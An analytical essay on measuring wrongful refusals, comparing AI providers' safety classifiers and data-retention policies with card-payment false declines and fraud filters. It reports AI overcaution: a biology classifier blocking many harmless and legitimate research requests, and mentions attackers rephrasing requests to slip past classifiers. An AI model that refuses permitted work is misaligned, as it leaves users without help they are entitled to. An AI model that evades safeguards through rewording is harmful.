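Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology safeguards shows how much a provider can learn without a lottery. The company consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to carve out harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, so most of the earlier fallbacks must have been on requests that Anthropic was now willing to answer. Its staff had identified which kinds of request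 to release within two months of the launch.

The sender's intent is harder to learn from a refused request. Two people could send the same request for different reasons, and a reviewer who sees only the text would have to classify both the same way. Some legitimate research also involves dangerous materials. A scientist who makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against, and researchers developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

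This helps explain why a provider might prefer the narrower definition of a false positive. A reviewer can tell from the request alone whether it falls outside the area the company meant to block, but applying the broader definition also requires knowing the user's intent.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more when harmful requests are rare. If they mislabel one in 100 harmless requests as harmful, they will report about 100 harmful requests among 10,000 even when there are none. At the invented costs, that would be enough to justify blocking all 10,000.

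Verified access gives the provider better evidence of intent. In *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide to verified access for security professionals, Anthropic tells members that its safeguards may still block some permitted work. Such a block is much more likely to be a mistake than one on an anonymous account. But members aren't a random sample of users. Attackers have reason to avoid an identity check, and so do some harmless people, like the engineer who objected to providing a document and waiting for approval. The share of harmful requests among verified users is therefore weak evidence of the share among everyone else.

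### Complaints, ratings and cancellations

Some users also give feedback after a refusal, but they may differ from those who don't. Online merchants have long had this problem with the orders they reject. Riskified's *How Consumers Respond To False Declines* reports that only a small percentage of rejected customers contact the merchant, and that fraudsters often complain too. It cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of merchants believed that fewer than 5% of their rejected orders were legitimate. In Riskified's own data, an average of 66% were legitimate. The company sells fraud screening and benefits from a high figure, so 66% may not be typical, but the gap is too wide for merchants to have had good information.

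Complaints could mislead an AI provider about the requests it blocks. Suppose, for illustration, that 9,700 of 10,000 blocked requests are harmless, and that 1% of the harmless users complain but 10% of the attackers do, because they have more to gain from a looser filter. The provider receives 97 honest complaints and 30 dishonest ones, so attackers sent 3% of the blocked requests but 24% of the complaints. A provider that assumed the complaints were representative would overestimate the attackers' share of blocked requests eightfold. It would also undercount its wrongful refusals by about 99% if it assumed that each one led to a complaint.

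Complaints are more informative when they come from someone who knows the user. Manapat gave the example of a business telling Stripe that customers it knows to be good can't get their payments through. A company that has built a product on an AI model may be able to vouch for its customers in the same way, but someone using a chatbot on their own has no one else to vouch for them.

A thumbs-down rating is easier to give than a complaint but harder to interpret. It may mean that the refusal was wrong, that the user disliked its tone or, after a fallback, that the weaker model made an error. Rephrasing is also ambiguous, because a user might reword a blocked question either to clarify a harmless purpose or to get past the classifier. If the provider treats a series of similar requests as evidence of an attack, a harmless user may face more checks for trying to explain. OpenAI's practice of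 temporarily checking everything from an account after a run of flagged requests could have this effect.

Users can't report a block they don't know about. Some of Fable 5's safeguards originally gave users no notice. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in June 2026, Anthropic said that invisible safeguards are harder for attackers to probe, so it could target them more narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false positives. It called this the wrong tradeoff, apologized and made the safeguards visible. While they were hidden, users could do little to correct the company's estimate of its false positives.

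A cancelled subscription is a clearer sign of loss, but it comes late and usually without a stated reason. A customer may leave over price, a better competitor or a finished project. Large companies may also keep paying while their employees quietly use another tool for the work the model refuses.

Users who stop asking are the hardest to count. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 sessions a month and blocks 5,000 of them, all from biologists. If the biologists take 3,000 of those to another model, the provider now blocks 2,000 of 97,000. Its refusal rate has fallen from 5% to about 2%, although the classifier hasn't changed and the biologists are no better served. Anthropic's advice against using Fable 5 for professional biology probably has a similar effect, since a researcher who follows it never appears in the count of refusals.

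### Keeping requests for 30 days

Reviewers can read a blocked request only if someone has kept it. Before Fable 5, some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention, meaning Anthropic didn't store their prompts or the model's answers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for all traffic on its most capable models. It said the data would help it defend against complex attacks and "identify and reduce false positives". It promised not to use the data to train new Claude models.

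Finding false positives seems to have been a secondary aim. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the help page that set out the rule in June, explained it entirely by the need to catch misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. Under the rule, a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if a system had flagged it for potential serious harm or if the customer had asked in writing. A log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access. These rules suit the study of wrongful blocks reasonably well, because a system has already flagged any blocked request, but they are less suited to finding harmful requests that every system missed.

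The retention rule reduced privacy mainly for businesses, since Anthropic already kept data from its consumer plans. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for these models and that customers couldn't opt out. Law firms, banks and drug companies handle privileged documents, nonpublic financial information and safety reports that only certain people may see. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as believing that the rule would be unpopular and a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

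OpenAI, by contrast, kept zero retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews an automated system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests. When the system flags a request, OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of the activity, but not the request itself. A customer who thinks the system has made a mistake can appeal and choose to share the content. OpenAI can therefore count alerts of each type but can read only the requests that customers choose to share, so this sample is biased in the same way as complaints.

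Less than two weeks later, Anthropic changed course as well. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets businesses store the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitoring continues, but flags go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. Until the system is ready, eligible organizations can use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. For everyone else, the default minimum retention period is still 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

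Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer is useful for "clearing false positives", and for these customers the reviewer will now be one of their own employees. A bank's security team can judge better than Anthropic whether a flagged request was legitimate, because it can ask the person who sent it. It can also find out what the interruption cost. Anthropic learns these things only if the bank tells it. The businesses most likely to qualify include those with the most sensitive work, where a wrongful refusal may be especially expensive, so Anthropic could stop finding out about some of its costliest mistakes.

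### Counting mistakes without knowing their cost

Providers can detect some wrongful refusals. They can count refusals, and where they keep the text, they can read a sample to estimate how many refused requests were plainly harmless. Anthropic knew that it was blocking many harmless biology questions before any user complained. Wrongful refusals are harder to detect among dual-use requests, where the text doesn't make the user's intent clear, and among requests from customers whose data the provider has agreed not to read.

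The cost of a wrong refusal is the hardest thing for a provider to learn from a refused request. A question about a virus may come from a student who will find the answer in a textbook a minute later, or from a laboratory that will lose a week. The provider's log may show the same blocked request for both. If the user then finishes the job with a competitor's model, the log shows only that the session ended, as it would after a successful session.

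A provider that can count its wrongful refusals but can't tell how much each one costs users will tend to fix the most common kind first. After Anthropic's August update, Fable 5 answered far more everyday health and education questions but still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Suppose, for illustration, that 850 of every 1,000 blocked biology requests had been everyday questions, with each refusal costing the user $1, and the other 150 had come from legitimate researchers, who lost $100 per refusal. Answering the everyday questions would cut wrongful refusals by 85% but users' losses by only about 5%.

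## What card payments measured about false declines

The card industry has tried for more than a decade to put a price on its wrongful refusals. The best-known estimate comes from *Future Proofing Card Authorization* (2015), a report that the payments research firm Javelin sold to its clients. In November 2014, Javelin surveyed 3,200 US consumers online about the previous 12 months. It concluded that 15% of cardholders, or 33 million people, had had at least one false decline. Javelin valued the falsely declined payments at $118 billion for 2014, compared with $9 billion lost to card fraud.

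A month later, the fraud-screening company Riskified sponsored Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives* (2015), a version of the findings for merchants. Other companies that sell fraud tools began citing the 13-to-1 ratio.

Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says* reports Javelin's finding that 39% of affected cardholders abandoned the card after a false decline, and another 25% used it less. Merchants lost customers too, even when the bank had made the decision. About 32% of affected cardholders stopped buying from the merchant, and 26% bought less. But customers react at least as strongly to fraud. When a criminal uses their card, 45% stop using it and about half use it less, so an issuer that approves more payments to keep its customers could lose some of them anyway.

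By 2017 the share of consumers affected had fallen from 15% to 6.7%, according to *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), another Javelin report. Its larger survey had 5,000 respondents, and the sampling error in either year was less than two points, too small to explain the drop. Issuers may have become more accurate, or Javelin may have asked the question differently.

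### Checking the ratio of 13 to 1

The $118 billion total works out to about $3,560 for each of the 33 million people affected. Yet about 60% of affected cardholders told Javelin that their declined payments came to less than $250 for the year. To produce the total, the other 40% would need to average about $8,700 each. Fewer than 200 of the 3,200 people in the sample were in that group, and Javelin reported their declined payments only as "$250 or more". Javelin combined the survey with census data, its own industry analysis and its own sales forecasts to reach the total, so much of the $118 billion must depend on those other inputs.

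The online part of the estimate is more plausible than the in-store part. It is about $9 billion, or roughly $720 per affected online shopper, and Verifi's *Authentication Dead-ends* gives a similar $8.6 billion for 2016. Nearly all the rest came from physical stores, at more than $5,000 per affected cardholder. The merchants' version of the study also cites US fraud losses for 2013 of $9 billion online and $6 billion in stores. False declines and fraud were therefore about equal online, and the imbalance between them comes almost entirely from the in-store estimate.

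Cardholders may also be wrong about why a payment failed. Rolfe's *Solving the Card Not Present false decline puzzle* describes research by Ethoca, a company that sells fraud-prevention services. The research found that most declined online payments fail because the cardholder doesn't have enough money. Someone who sees only "declined" at the checkout could easily blame the fraud filter.

Even if the $118 billion were accurate, it would overstate the loss to set against the $9 billion, because it is the full price of everything people tried to buy. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* points out that cardholders often keep trying cards until one works, so many of them will have paid another way. When a sale does fall through, the merchant still has the goods and loses only its margin. If half of the customers paid another way and merchants would have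 earned a 30% margin on the rest, the loss falls to about $18 billion, which is about 2 times the $9 billion rather than 13.

The $9 billion is the fraud that got through while issuers were declining suspicious payments, and it would have been higher without those declines. Javelin didn't estimate how much fraud the declines prevented, which an issuer would need to know to judge whether they were worthwhile. On the assumptions above, the filters would have paid for themselves if they stopped about two-thirds of attempted fraud by value. Even then, they could have been too strict, because the right threshold depends on how much fraud issuers prevented by declining the least suspicious of the payments they declined.

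### Tracing the larger estimates

The most inflated figure in circulation for false declines is $443 billion. It seems to have started with Aite Group's *Chargebacks and False Declines* (2016), for which the firm interviewed 35 executives from merchants, banks, card networks and vendors. In a Paypers article (Mual, 2018), Julie Fergerson of Ethoca gave Aite's estimate as $264 billion for 2016, rising to $331 billion in 2018. That estimate covered payments that US issuers wrongly declined, both in stores and online. Ethoca's own estimate for online card payments declined worldwide, for any reason, was $146 billion a year, so much of Aite's figure must have come from stores.

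ClearSale, which sells fraud screening, sponsored Aite Group's *The E-Commerce Conundrum* (2019), which was based on an online survey of executives at 100 US online merchants. ClearSale's *False Declines Lead to More Losses than Fraud* announced the finding that false declines would cost $443 billion by 2021, nearly 70 times the $6.4 billion that merchants would lose to online fraud. The $443 billion is what Aite's earlier series would reach if it kept growing by about 10% a year, so that figure probably includes purchases in stores, which the $6.4 billion excludes.

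The 2021 forecast can't be for online sales alone, because false declines would then have equaled 46% of the roughly $960 billion Americans spent online that year. According to ClearSale's *New Data*, 61% of the merchants surveyed put their own false decline rate between 1.1% and 5%, and only 3% put it above 10%. The research firm, by then called Aite-Novarica, later estimated an average rate of 1.16%. Experian's *The E-Commerce Fraud Enigma* (2024) multiplies this rate by US online sales to get about $11 billion for 2021, one-fortieth of the forecast.

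The larger number is still cited. PNC's *Payment Optimization in the Digital Era*, which advertises the bank's service for raising approval rates, tells merchants that false declines cost $443 billion globally each year. Its source is another payments company. The figure was originally a forecast for 2021, based on interviews and surveys in the US.

Other estimates are better supported but also come from companies with something to sell. *Checkout.com research finds US businesses lag behind in payment performance* (2023) reports an estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics, which surveyed 1,500 businesses and more than 8,000 consumers. It estimated that merchants in the US, the UK, France and Germany lost $50.7 billion to false declines in 2022, including $42.4 billion in the US. The average US business lost 2.1% of its revenue, compared with 1% in Germany. Checkout.com, a payments company,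 published the announcement, which also promotes one of its products that raises approval rates.

Datos Insights (formerly Aite) interviewed senior staff at 200 US and UK online merchants in 2023. Based on these interviews, *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends* (Mattei and Inhofe, 2024) estimated that false declines amounted to 1.51% of online sales. It put the worldwide loss for 2023 at $151 billion, compared with $25 billion of fraud for which merchants were liable. Visa, which sells fraud-screening services, included the global estimates in *The Future of E-Commerce* (2024). The $151 billion is 1.51% of $10 trillion, a total that includes sales between businesses. The merchants interviewed were all in the US or UK and had annual sales of at least $100 million, so the rate may not hold for a small shop in Brazil or a wholesaler in China.

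The trade publication PYMNTS gives a much higher figure for the US alone. It reports that false declines put nearly $160 billion of sales at risk in 2023, and that merchants would permanently lose more than $80 billion of that. PYMNTS produced the study with Nuvei, a payments company, and also reports that 11% of US online payments fail. On US online sales of $1.1 trillion, 11% would be about $120 billion. The sales reported to be at risk from false declines therefore exceed the value of all failed payments, unless the failed payments were unusually large or the study defined online sales more broadly.

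The weakest estimates are based on hardly any data. FF News reported a live poll at an industry event held by Riskified, where 47% of respondents guessed that merchants decline up to 5% of legitimate orders. The write-up treated "up to 5%" as 5% and converted it into about $50 billion of lost revenue.

Restricting the better-documented estimates to US online sales makes them easier to compare.

| Estimate | Year | US online sales wrongly declined | Share of US online sales | Company that sponsored or promoted it |
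|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin | 2014 | $9 billion | 2.5% | Riskified |
| Aite-Novarica, cited by Experian | 2021 | $11 billion | 1.2% | Experian |
| Oxford Economics for Checkout.com | 2022 | $42 billion | About 4% | Checkout.com |
| Mattei and Inhofe | 2023 | $17 billion | 1.5% | Visa |
| PYMNTS, after recovery efforts | 2023 | More than $80 billion | About 7% | Nuvei |

The estimates differ partly because the studies define false declines differently. Javelin asked consumers, who can't tell whether the bank or the merchant turned them down. Datos asked merchants, who know about their own filters but often can't see why a bank declined a payment. Some studies count every sale that a filter wrongly stopped, while others try to subtract those that went through on a second attempt.

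Estimates of how many rejected payments are legitimate vary just as widely. American Banker's *New fraud controls increased false declines online* reports an estimate of about 20% from CMSPI, a research firm that works on retailers' payment costs. Stewart's *Online Merchants Fear Fraud, But the Bigger Problem is False Declines* gives 25% for physical goods and 34% for digital ones, from a Javelin survey of 500 merchants that the fraud-tool company Vesta backed. ClearSale says at least 58%, and Riskified found 66% in its own data. CMSPI's rate is lowest partly because it counts rejections of every kind, including those for lack of funds. ClearSale and Riskified count only orders that looked suspicious, and they earn money by approving orders that others would reject.

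Excluding PYMNTS, estimates of false declines range from about 1.2% to 4% of US online sales. If half of the declined customers buy anyway and the margin on the lost sales is 30%, merchants lose profit equal to between 0.17% and 0.6% of sales. Datos puts their fraud losses at about 0.25% of sales, so on these assumptions false declines cost merchants between two-thirds as much as fraud and a little over twice as much. The industry has overlooked a large cost, but it is far less than 13 or 70 times the cost of fraud.

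Independent academic estimates for a whole market are scarce. *Declined card transactions*, a journal article on online card payments in Europe, finds that issuers decline 10% of domestic payments and 18% of cross-border ones, worth €60 billion a year. It describes a potential revenue gap of €15 billion, but this includes declines caused by technical failures and out-of-date card details as well as suspected fraud. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* uses the company's own records to describe how it improved its system, but doesn't estimate losses elsewhere. It also notes that the bank can still decline a payment after the merchant approves it.

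### What one bank's records show

The most detailed public calculation of an issuer's own losses is in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), by Wedge, Kanter and colleagues at MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA. They had about 900 million transactions from 7 million BBVA cards over roughly three years, along with the bank's fraud reports. About one transaction in 7,400 involved fraudulent use of a card number.

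BBVA's existing system scored each payment using only that payment's details. The researchers' system also used the card's history, such as the average amount spent, the usual time between payments and the number of countries where the customer had used it. Their software generated these measures automatically, and together with the payment's own details they gave the model 236 inputs. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 2.7 million transactions. They then used another 326,000 to choose a threshold and 1.85 million to test the result.

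At first, they chose the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms while catching at least 89% of frauds. Later, they multiplied each payment's fraud probability by its amount before applying a threshold, to make the system stricter with large payments.

| System | Legitimate payments flagged | Cost of flagging them | Frauds missed | Cost of missed fraud | Total cost to BBVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
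| Existing system | 289,124 | €319,000 | 4,741 | €125,000 | €445,000 |
| New system, ignoring amounts | 53,592 | €39,000 | 5,247 | €639,000 | €678,000 |
| New system, weighing amounts | 133,254 | €184,000 | 4,729 | €72,000 | €255,000 |

The first version of the new system cut false positives by 81% but would have cost the bank 50% more than the old one. It missed only about 500 more frauds, but they were much larger. The second version cut false positives by less, 54%, but saved about €190,000, of which roughly €136,000 came from fewer false declines and €54,000 from less missed fraud.

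To put a cost on each false positive, Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the blocked sales would still go through on the same card at a second attempt. On the other half, the bank would lose its interchange, which they set at 1.75%. A false decline on a €100 purchase therefore costs the issuer:

€100 × 0.5 × 1.75% = about €0.88

The ratio of false declines to missed fraud depends heavily on what is counted. At €0.88 of interchange per €100, the existing system's €319,000 of lost interchange corresponds to about €36.5 million of legitimate purchases. Comparing gross sales with missed fraud, as Javelin did, would give a ratio of nearly 300 to 1, whereas using the bank's own losses gives less than 3 to 1.

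Wedge and colleagues tested the systems only on cards with at least one fraud. The existing system flagged about 16% of the legitimate payments on those cards, a rate that would be intolerable across a bank's whole business. They expected BBVA to save much more than €190,000 a year, since the test covered only a small fraction of its traffic, but scaling up the test result would not give the total because the cards were not typical. They also assumed that the bank refunds all fraud, and left the effect on customer loyalty for later work.

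That last omission greatly lowers the threshold. If a false decline cost the bank only €0.88 and a fraud cost it the full €100, the bank should decline any €100 payment with more than about a 0.9% chance of fraud. Elkan's threshold for a $100 payment was about 15%, almost entirely because he included $20 for annoying the customer. How cautious a bank should be therefore depends mostly on how many customers use the card less after a false decline.

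### Customers who use the card less

Account records are better evidence than surveys of how people respond to false declines, because they show what people did. Fiserv, a technology company whose clients issue about 20 million US cards, studied cards that had received two or more false declines. American Banker reports that the number of active cards fell by 20%, and that monthly spending dropped by 15% compared with cards that had none. In Javelin's survey, 39% said they had abandoned a card, many of them presumably after only one decline, so people may abandon cards less often than they say.

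Even the 15% may be too high. Cards with two or more false declines had an average monthly spend of $2,100 to begin with, compared with $1,450 for cards with one and about $850 for cards with none. People who use a card more give the filter more chances to make a mistake. A burst of spending, such as on a holiday or a house move, can also trigger declines and then end by itself. Some of the drop Fiserv observed would probably have happened without the declines. Fiserv also sells an app that it recommends for reducing false declines.

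If the declines did cause the whole drop, the issuer would lose $315 of spending a month. At BBVA's rate, that is about $5.50 in interchange, or $33 over six months. That is about $17 for each of the two declines, close to Elkan's invented $20 and around 20 times the interchange lost on a blocked $100 purchase. Most of the issuer's loss would therefore come later, as slightly lower spending on an account that is still open, where it is easy to miss. Much of that spending presumably moves to another bank's card, so other issuers recover part of the lost interchange.

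The losses also fall much more heavily on some customers than others. FICO, which makes a widely used fraud score, reports in *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* that the 20% of accounts with the highest spending accounted for about 75% of the value of wrongly declined payments, or 12 times as much per account as the rest. Most of that gap exists because these customers made 70% of all purchases by value. Per dollar of attempted spending, the amount wrongly declined was only about 30% higher for them than for other customers.

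Javelin found a similar pattern among cardholders. About 22% of those earning $100,000 or more and 24% of those born in 1980 or later reported a false decline, compared with 15% overall. After a false decline, 42% of younger customers stopped buying from the merchant, compared with 32% of all affected cardholders and 29% of high earners. These figures don't support Javelin's warning to merchants that high earners were especially likely to leave.

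An average false decline rate doesn't show this concentration. A bank can at least identify its most valuable customers from their spending records, but an AI provider can't tell whose blocked question was worth the most.

### Who bears the loss

When the issuer declines a payment, the merchant usually loses more from the sale than the issuer does. Suppose the merchant's margin on the €100 purchase is 30%. If the half of customers who don't succeed on the same card all give up, the merchant loses an average of €15 per false decline, 17 times the issuer's €0.88. If half of those customers pay with another card instead, the merchant loses €7.50, still nearly nine times as much as the issuer. The issuer therefore bears only about 5% to 10% of their combined loss on the sale, which doesn't include the cardholder's trouble.

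The merchant also cannot overrule the issuing bank. The Fraud Practice's *Card Issuer False Positives Represent $118 Billion in Lost Processing Volume* explains that processing a payment without the bank's approval results in a chargeback, so a merchant who knows the customer is genuine still loses the sale unless the customer pays another way.

False declines cost merchants as a group less than the sum of their individual losses, because some of the lost sales go to other merchants. Oxford Economics' *Black Boxes and Paradoxes* (2020), an earlier study with Checkout.com, estimated that false declines cost merchants $20.3 billion in 2019. Of this, $12.7 billion, or more than 60%, went to competitors, and the other $7.6 billion was lost to merchants altogether. When a declined customer buys the same shoes from another shop, the customer loses a few minutes and the second shop gains what the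 first one lost.

Issuers don't bear all of the fraud either, but their 28% share on US debit cards is well above 5% to 10%, so a bank that considered only the individual payment would decline too many. The risk of losing the customer is a reason to decline fewer, and if Fiserv's figures are even roughly right, it could outweigh everything else in the calculation. But a bank will act on that risk only if it connects the customer's lower spending to the decline.

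Merchants also run their own fraud filters, and they bear most of the loss when a filter wrongly declines a sale. They should have good reason to measure these mistakes, yet many do it poorly. When Datos compared merchants' own estimates with rates calculated from the data they supplied, 53% believed they falsely declined less than 1% of sales, but only 34% did. Only 12% thought their rate was 3% or higher, but 44% had rates above 3%. Among merchants with sales under $1 billion, 74% had rates above 3%, compared with 19% of larger ones. Bearing the loss from wrongful refusals is therefore not enough to make a firm aware of them, which is likely to be as true of AI providers as of merchants.

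About 70% of the merchants in the Datos survey tracked false declines. The most common method was to look for customers who tried again and succeeded, which misses everyone who gave up. Only about one merchant in eight relied mainly on deliberately approving some suspicious orders, as Stripe did. Asked about their priorities, 40% of the US merchants named minimizing fraud losses and 22% named minimizing false declines.

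## How card issuers, merchants and networks reduced false declines

Minimizing fraud losses may be the wrong first priority for a merchant. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022), McKenzie, who writes about payments and finance, pointed out that a business could end fraud by trusting nobody, but it would also sell almost nothing. Checks that stop thieves also put off some honest buyers, so a merchant should add checks only while the fraud they prevent would cost more than the sales they lose. It will normally reach that point while some fraud remains. In Complex Systems' *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, McKenzie traced the 2022 title to an earlier book that made the same argument about whole economies.

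A merchant can use the formula for the refusal threshold to decide how much fraud risk to accept. Suppose it earns a 30% margin on a $100 order. Rejecting a good order loses $30 of profit, and approving a fraudulent one loses goods that cost $70. The threshold is 30 / (30 + 70), or 30%, the same as the margin. A shop selling game consoles at a 5% margin should therefore reject any order with more than a 5% chance of fraud, while a software company with a 90% margin has a 90% threshold and should accept almost every order.

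McKenzie describes a similar pattern. Software and video game companies tolerate a lot of fraud, whereas a seller of Apple hardware may hold every first order until staff have spoken to the buyer. The calculation leaves out three factors. Including chargeback fees and customers who pay another way after a decline would lower the threshold, while including customers who never return would raise it.

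### Asking the cardholder

An issuer that suspects fraud can ask the cardholder whether a payment is genuine, but rarely before it has to decide. Under Visa's public rulebook (2024), an issuer has ten seconds to respond to a payment request, or five in Europe, before Visa responds on its behalf. The issuer therefore usually declines the payment, texts the cardholder, and lets a second attempt through if the cardholder confirms that the payment was genuine.

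A text alert to the customer can turn a lost sale into a short delay. Suppose a false decline costs an issuer $18, mostly because the customer uses the card less afterward, and an alert cuts that to $2. If the issuer would bear the full loss from fraud on a $100 payment, the probability of fraud at which declining becomes worthwhile falls from about 15% to 2%. The issuer can then justify interrupting many more customers, so alerts may increase the number of false declines while reducing the harm from each.

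Alerts also give issuers feedback they otherwise lack. When a cardholder answers yes, the issuer learns of a false decline within minutes, without having to approve any suspicious payments to find out. The count is imperfect, because some people ignore the text or use another card, and a thief who controls the phone can answer yes. Alerts help issuers that already wanted to keep their customers but didn't know when they had wrongly refused them, though they don't change who bears the losses from fraud and false declines.

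Aite Group's *Combating False Declines Through Customer Engagement* (2017) draws on a January 2017 survey of 1,095 US consumers about false declines and the technologies that might reduce them. People with higher incomes were more inclined to leave their bank after a false decline. Javelin's earlier survey measured a different loss, customers leaving the merchant, and found high earners slightly less likely than others to do so. If Aite Group is right, a bank has the most to gain from sending alerts to its richer customers. But the survey can't show how many false declines the alerts turn into completed sales, or how many customers they keep from leaving.

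Merchants contact buyers less often than banks do. Among the merchants in Mattei and Inhofe's survey that tracked false declines, only 17% in the US and 11% in the UK identified them mainly by asking customers about suspicious orders. A merchant can also require a one-time code before accepting an order, and about three-quarters of the merchants did so. McKenzie gives the example of texting a code only to buyers with especially risky orders. Most honest buyers never see the code, but a gang that places thousands of orders needs thousands of phone numbers. Criminals increasingly get around the codes by tricking people into revealing them.

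### Authentication and who pays for fraud

With 3-D Secure, a merchant sends the card issuer details of an online purchase so it can check the buyer before the payment goes ahead. The issuer may accept the details alone or ask the buyer for a code or a fingerprint. Merchants normally pay for fraud on online card sales, but if the issuer has authenticated the buyer, it usually bears the loss instead.

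The liability shift gives the merchant much less reason to reject a suspicious order, so its filter can wrongly reject fewer buyers, but the issuer now has more to lose from fraud. In Mattei and Inhofe's survey, fraud averaged 0.31% of online sales and merchants paid for 0.25%, which left banks with about a fifth of the losses. Suppose an issuer expects to bear $20 of a $100 fraud and loses $0.88 of interchange when it wrongly declines a payment. It should then decline payments with more than about a 4% chance of fraud. If it becomes liable for the full $100, that threshold drops to 0.9%. Authentication will therefore reduce the issuer's false declines only if passing the check makes an honest buyer look about five times less risky. A correct code or a fingerprint should often do that, but a weak check might not.

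A merchant could also abuse the arrangement by sending risky orders through 3-D Secure and leaving the issuer with the losses. Visa's 2024 rules limited this in the US. If fraud on a merchant's authenticated domestic payments reached both $7,500 and 0.75% of their value in a month, issuers could charge it back to the merchant's side. Visa has since replaced that program.

The extra step also loses sales. A merchant with a 30% margin might lose 0.25% of its sales to fraud, the average in the survey. If authentication ended all that fraud but made more than about 1 in 120 buyers give up, the merchant would lose more than it saved, even counting the stolen goods at full price. It could lose a few more buyers and still break even if it also switched off a filter that had been rejecting good orders.

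In the US, 88% of merchants in the survey said that they or their fraud provider used 3-D Secure, yet Mattei and Inhofe describe its use in North America as still quite low. The difference may arise because merchants can have access to the tool but apply it only to their riskiest orders.

European merchants had less choice, because the EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication, with some exemptions. Buyers must provide two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). Mattei and Inhofe report that some merchants at first saw more buyers abandon their purchases, and that the rule proved very effective against fraud. They give no figures for either effect, so it is unclear from their report whether the fraud prevented was worth more than the sales lost. Merchants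 and consumers bore the lost sales, although regulators had made the decision.

### More data and clearer reasons

An issuer may decline a good payment because the merchant left out information that would have made it look normal. PNC advises merchants to send the billing address and the card's security code, and to mark payments that use a stored card or belong to a subscription. Without that mark, an issuer could mistake a monthly charge for an attempt to use stolen card details. Merchants can also use network tokens, which replace the card number, work only with one merchant, and update when the bank replaces the card.

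These measures help the issuer tell honest buyers from thieves without shifting losses between firms. The merchant has a stronger reason than the issuer to pay for them, because it usually loses more from a false decline.

It is hard to say how much these measures have reduced false declines. PNC, which sells such services, reports that up to 15% of recurring payments fail because of outdated card details. Merchants can recover many of those sales by updating the details automatically, but the failed payments count as false declines here only if the bank suspected fraud. Visa also promotes such tools and has announced token and authentication programs in Canada that aim to improve both security and approval rates (Visa, 2026).

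Issuers also need to tell merchants why they declined a payment. In the study by PYMNTS and Nuvei, eight in ten online retailers said they had trouble identifying why payments fail. Visa requires issuers to send the decline code that most accurately describes their reason, and limits how often merchants may retry a declined payment.

| Reason for the decline | Examples | Further attempts allowed |
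|---|---|---|
| The issuer will never approve it | Stolen card, closed account | None |
| The issuer can't approve it now | Not enough money, suspected fraud | Up to 15 in 30 days |
| The payment details need checking | Expired card, wrong PIN or security code | Up to 15 in 30 days |
| No other code applies | Generic decline | Up to 15 in 30 days |

A merchant that receives a "suspected fraud" decline code can ask the customer to contact the bank and try again. If the code is for insufficient funds, the merchant can suggest another card and avoid counting the lost sale as a false decline. Issuers may use generic codes only when no other code fits, because generic codes do little to help merchants advise customers or count false declines.

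According to Kalixa's *Visa System Integrity Fees*, Visa charges fees to encourage correct handling of declines, both to reduce fraud and to improve approval rates. Mastercard has made its decline codes more specific, and Galileo's *Card Network Mandates* describes codes introduced in June 2025 for closed accounts and accounts that aren't yet active. Those codes prevent pointless retries, but they do little for an honest customer whose payment looked like fraud.

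### Paying a firm only for approved orders

Some merchants let an outside firm decide which orders to accept. If the firm charges the same fee for every order it screens and has no liability for fraud, it loses nothing directly by declining a legitimate order or approving a fraudulent one. Companies such as Riskified sell an approval guarantee, under which they reimburse the merchant for fraud chargebacks and earn a fee only on the orders they approve, so a false decline costs them the fee.

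The guarantee gives the firm a reason to avoid both errors, but the firm still has reason to be far stricter than the merchant, because its fee is much smaller than what the merchant loses when a good customer is rejected. Suppose the firm charges 1% of each approved order. On a $100 order, it loses $1 by rejecting a good customer and $99 by approving a fraudulent order, since it keeps the fee but repays the $100. It therefore does best to reject any order with more than a 1% chance of fraud, while the merchant in the earlier example would have accepted orders with up to a 30% chance.

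The merchant could close part of that gap with a contract that sets a minimum approval rate or pays the firm more for riskier orders. Suppose a $100 order has an 8% chance of being fraudulent and the merchant pays the firm $10 to approve it. The firm makes $2 on average after covering fraud, and the merchant keeps $20 of its $30 margin. At a flat fee of $1, the firm would reject the order and both would earn nothing from it. A minimum approval rate has drawbacks, because a merchant that no longer pays for fraud will want the firm to approve nearly every order.

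In Mattei and Inhofe's survey, 73% of the US merchants and 77% of the UK merchants outsourced fraud management in 2023, but none had a guarantee, a contract that transfers liability to the provider. Among those that outsourced, 61% in the US and 52% in the UK said they were likely or very likely to transfer liability within two years, though some may never have done so. The survey therefore offers no evidence of how guarantees affect false declines.

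### Targets for risk teams

If a merchant judges its in-house fraud team only by fraud losses, the team gains nothing by approving a doubtful order and may have to explain itself if the order turns out to be fraudulent. The merchant can correct this by also holding the team responsible for false declines.

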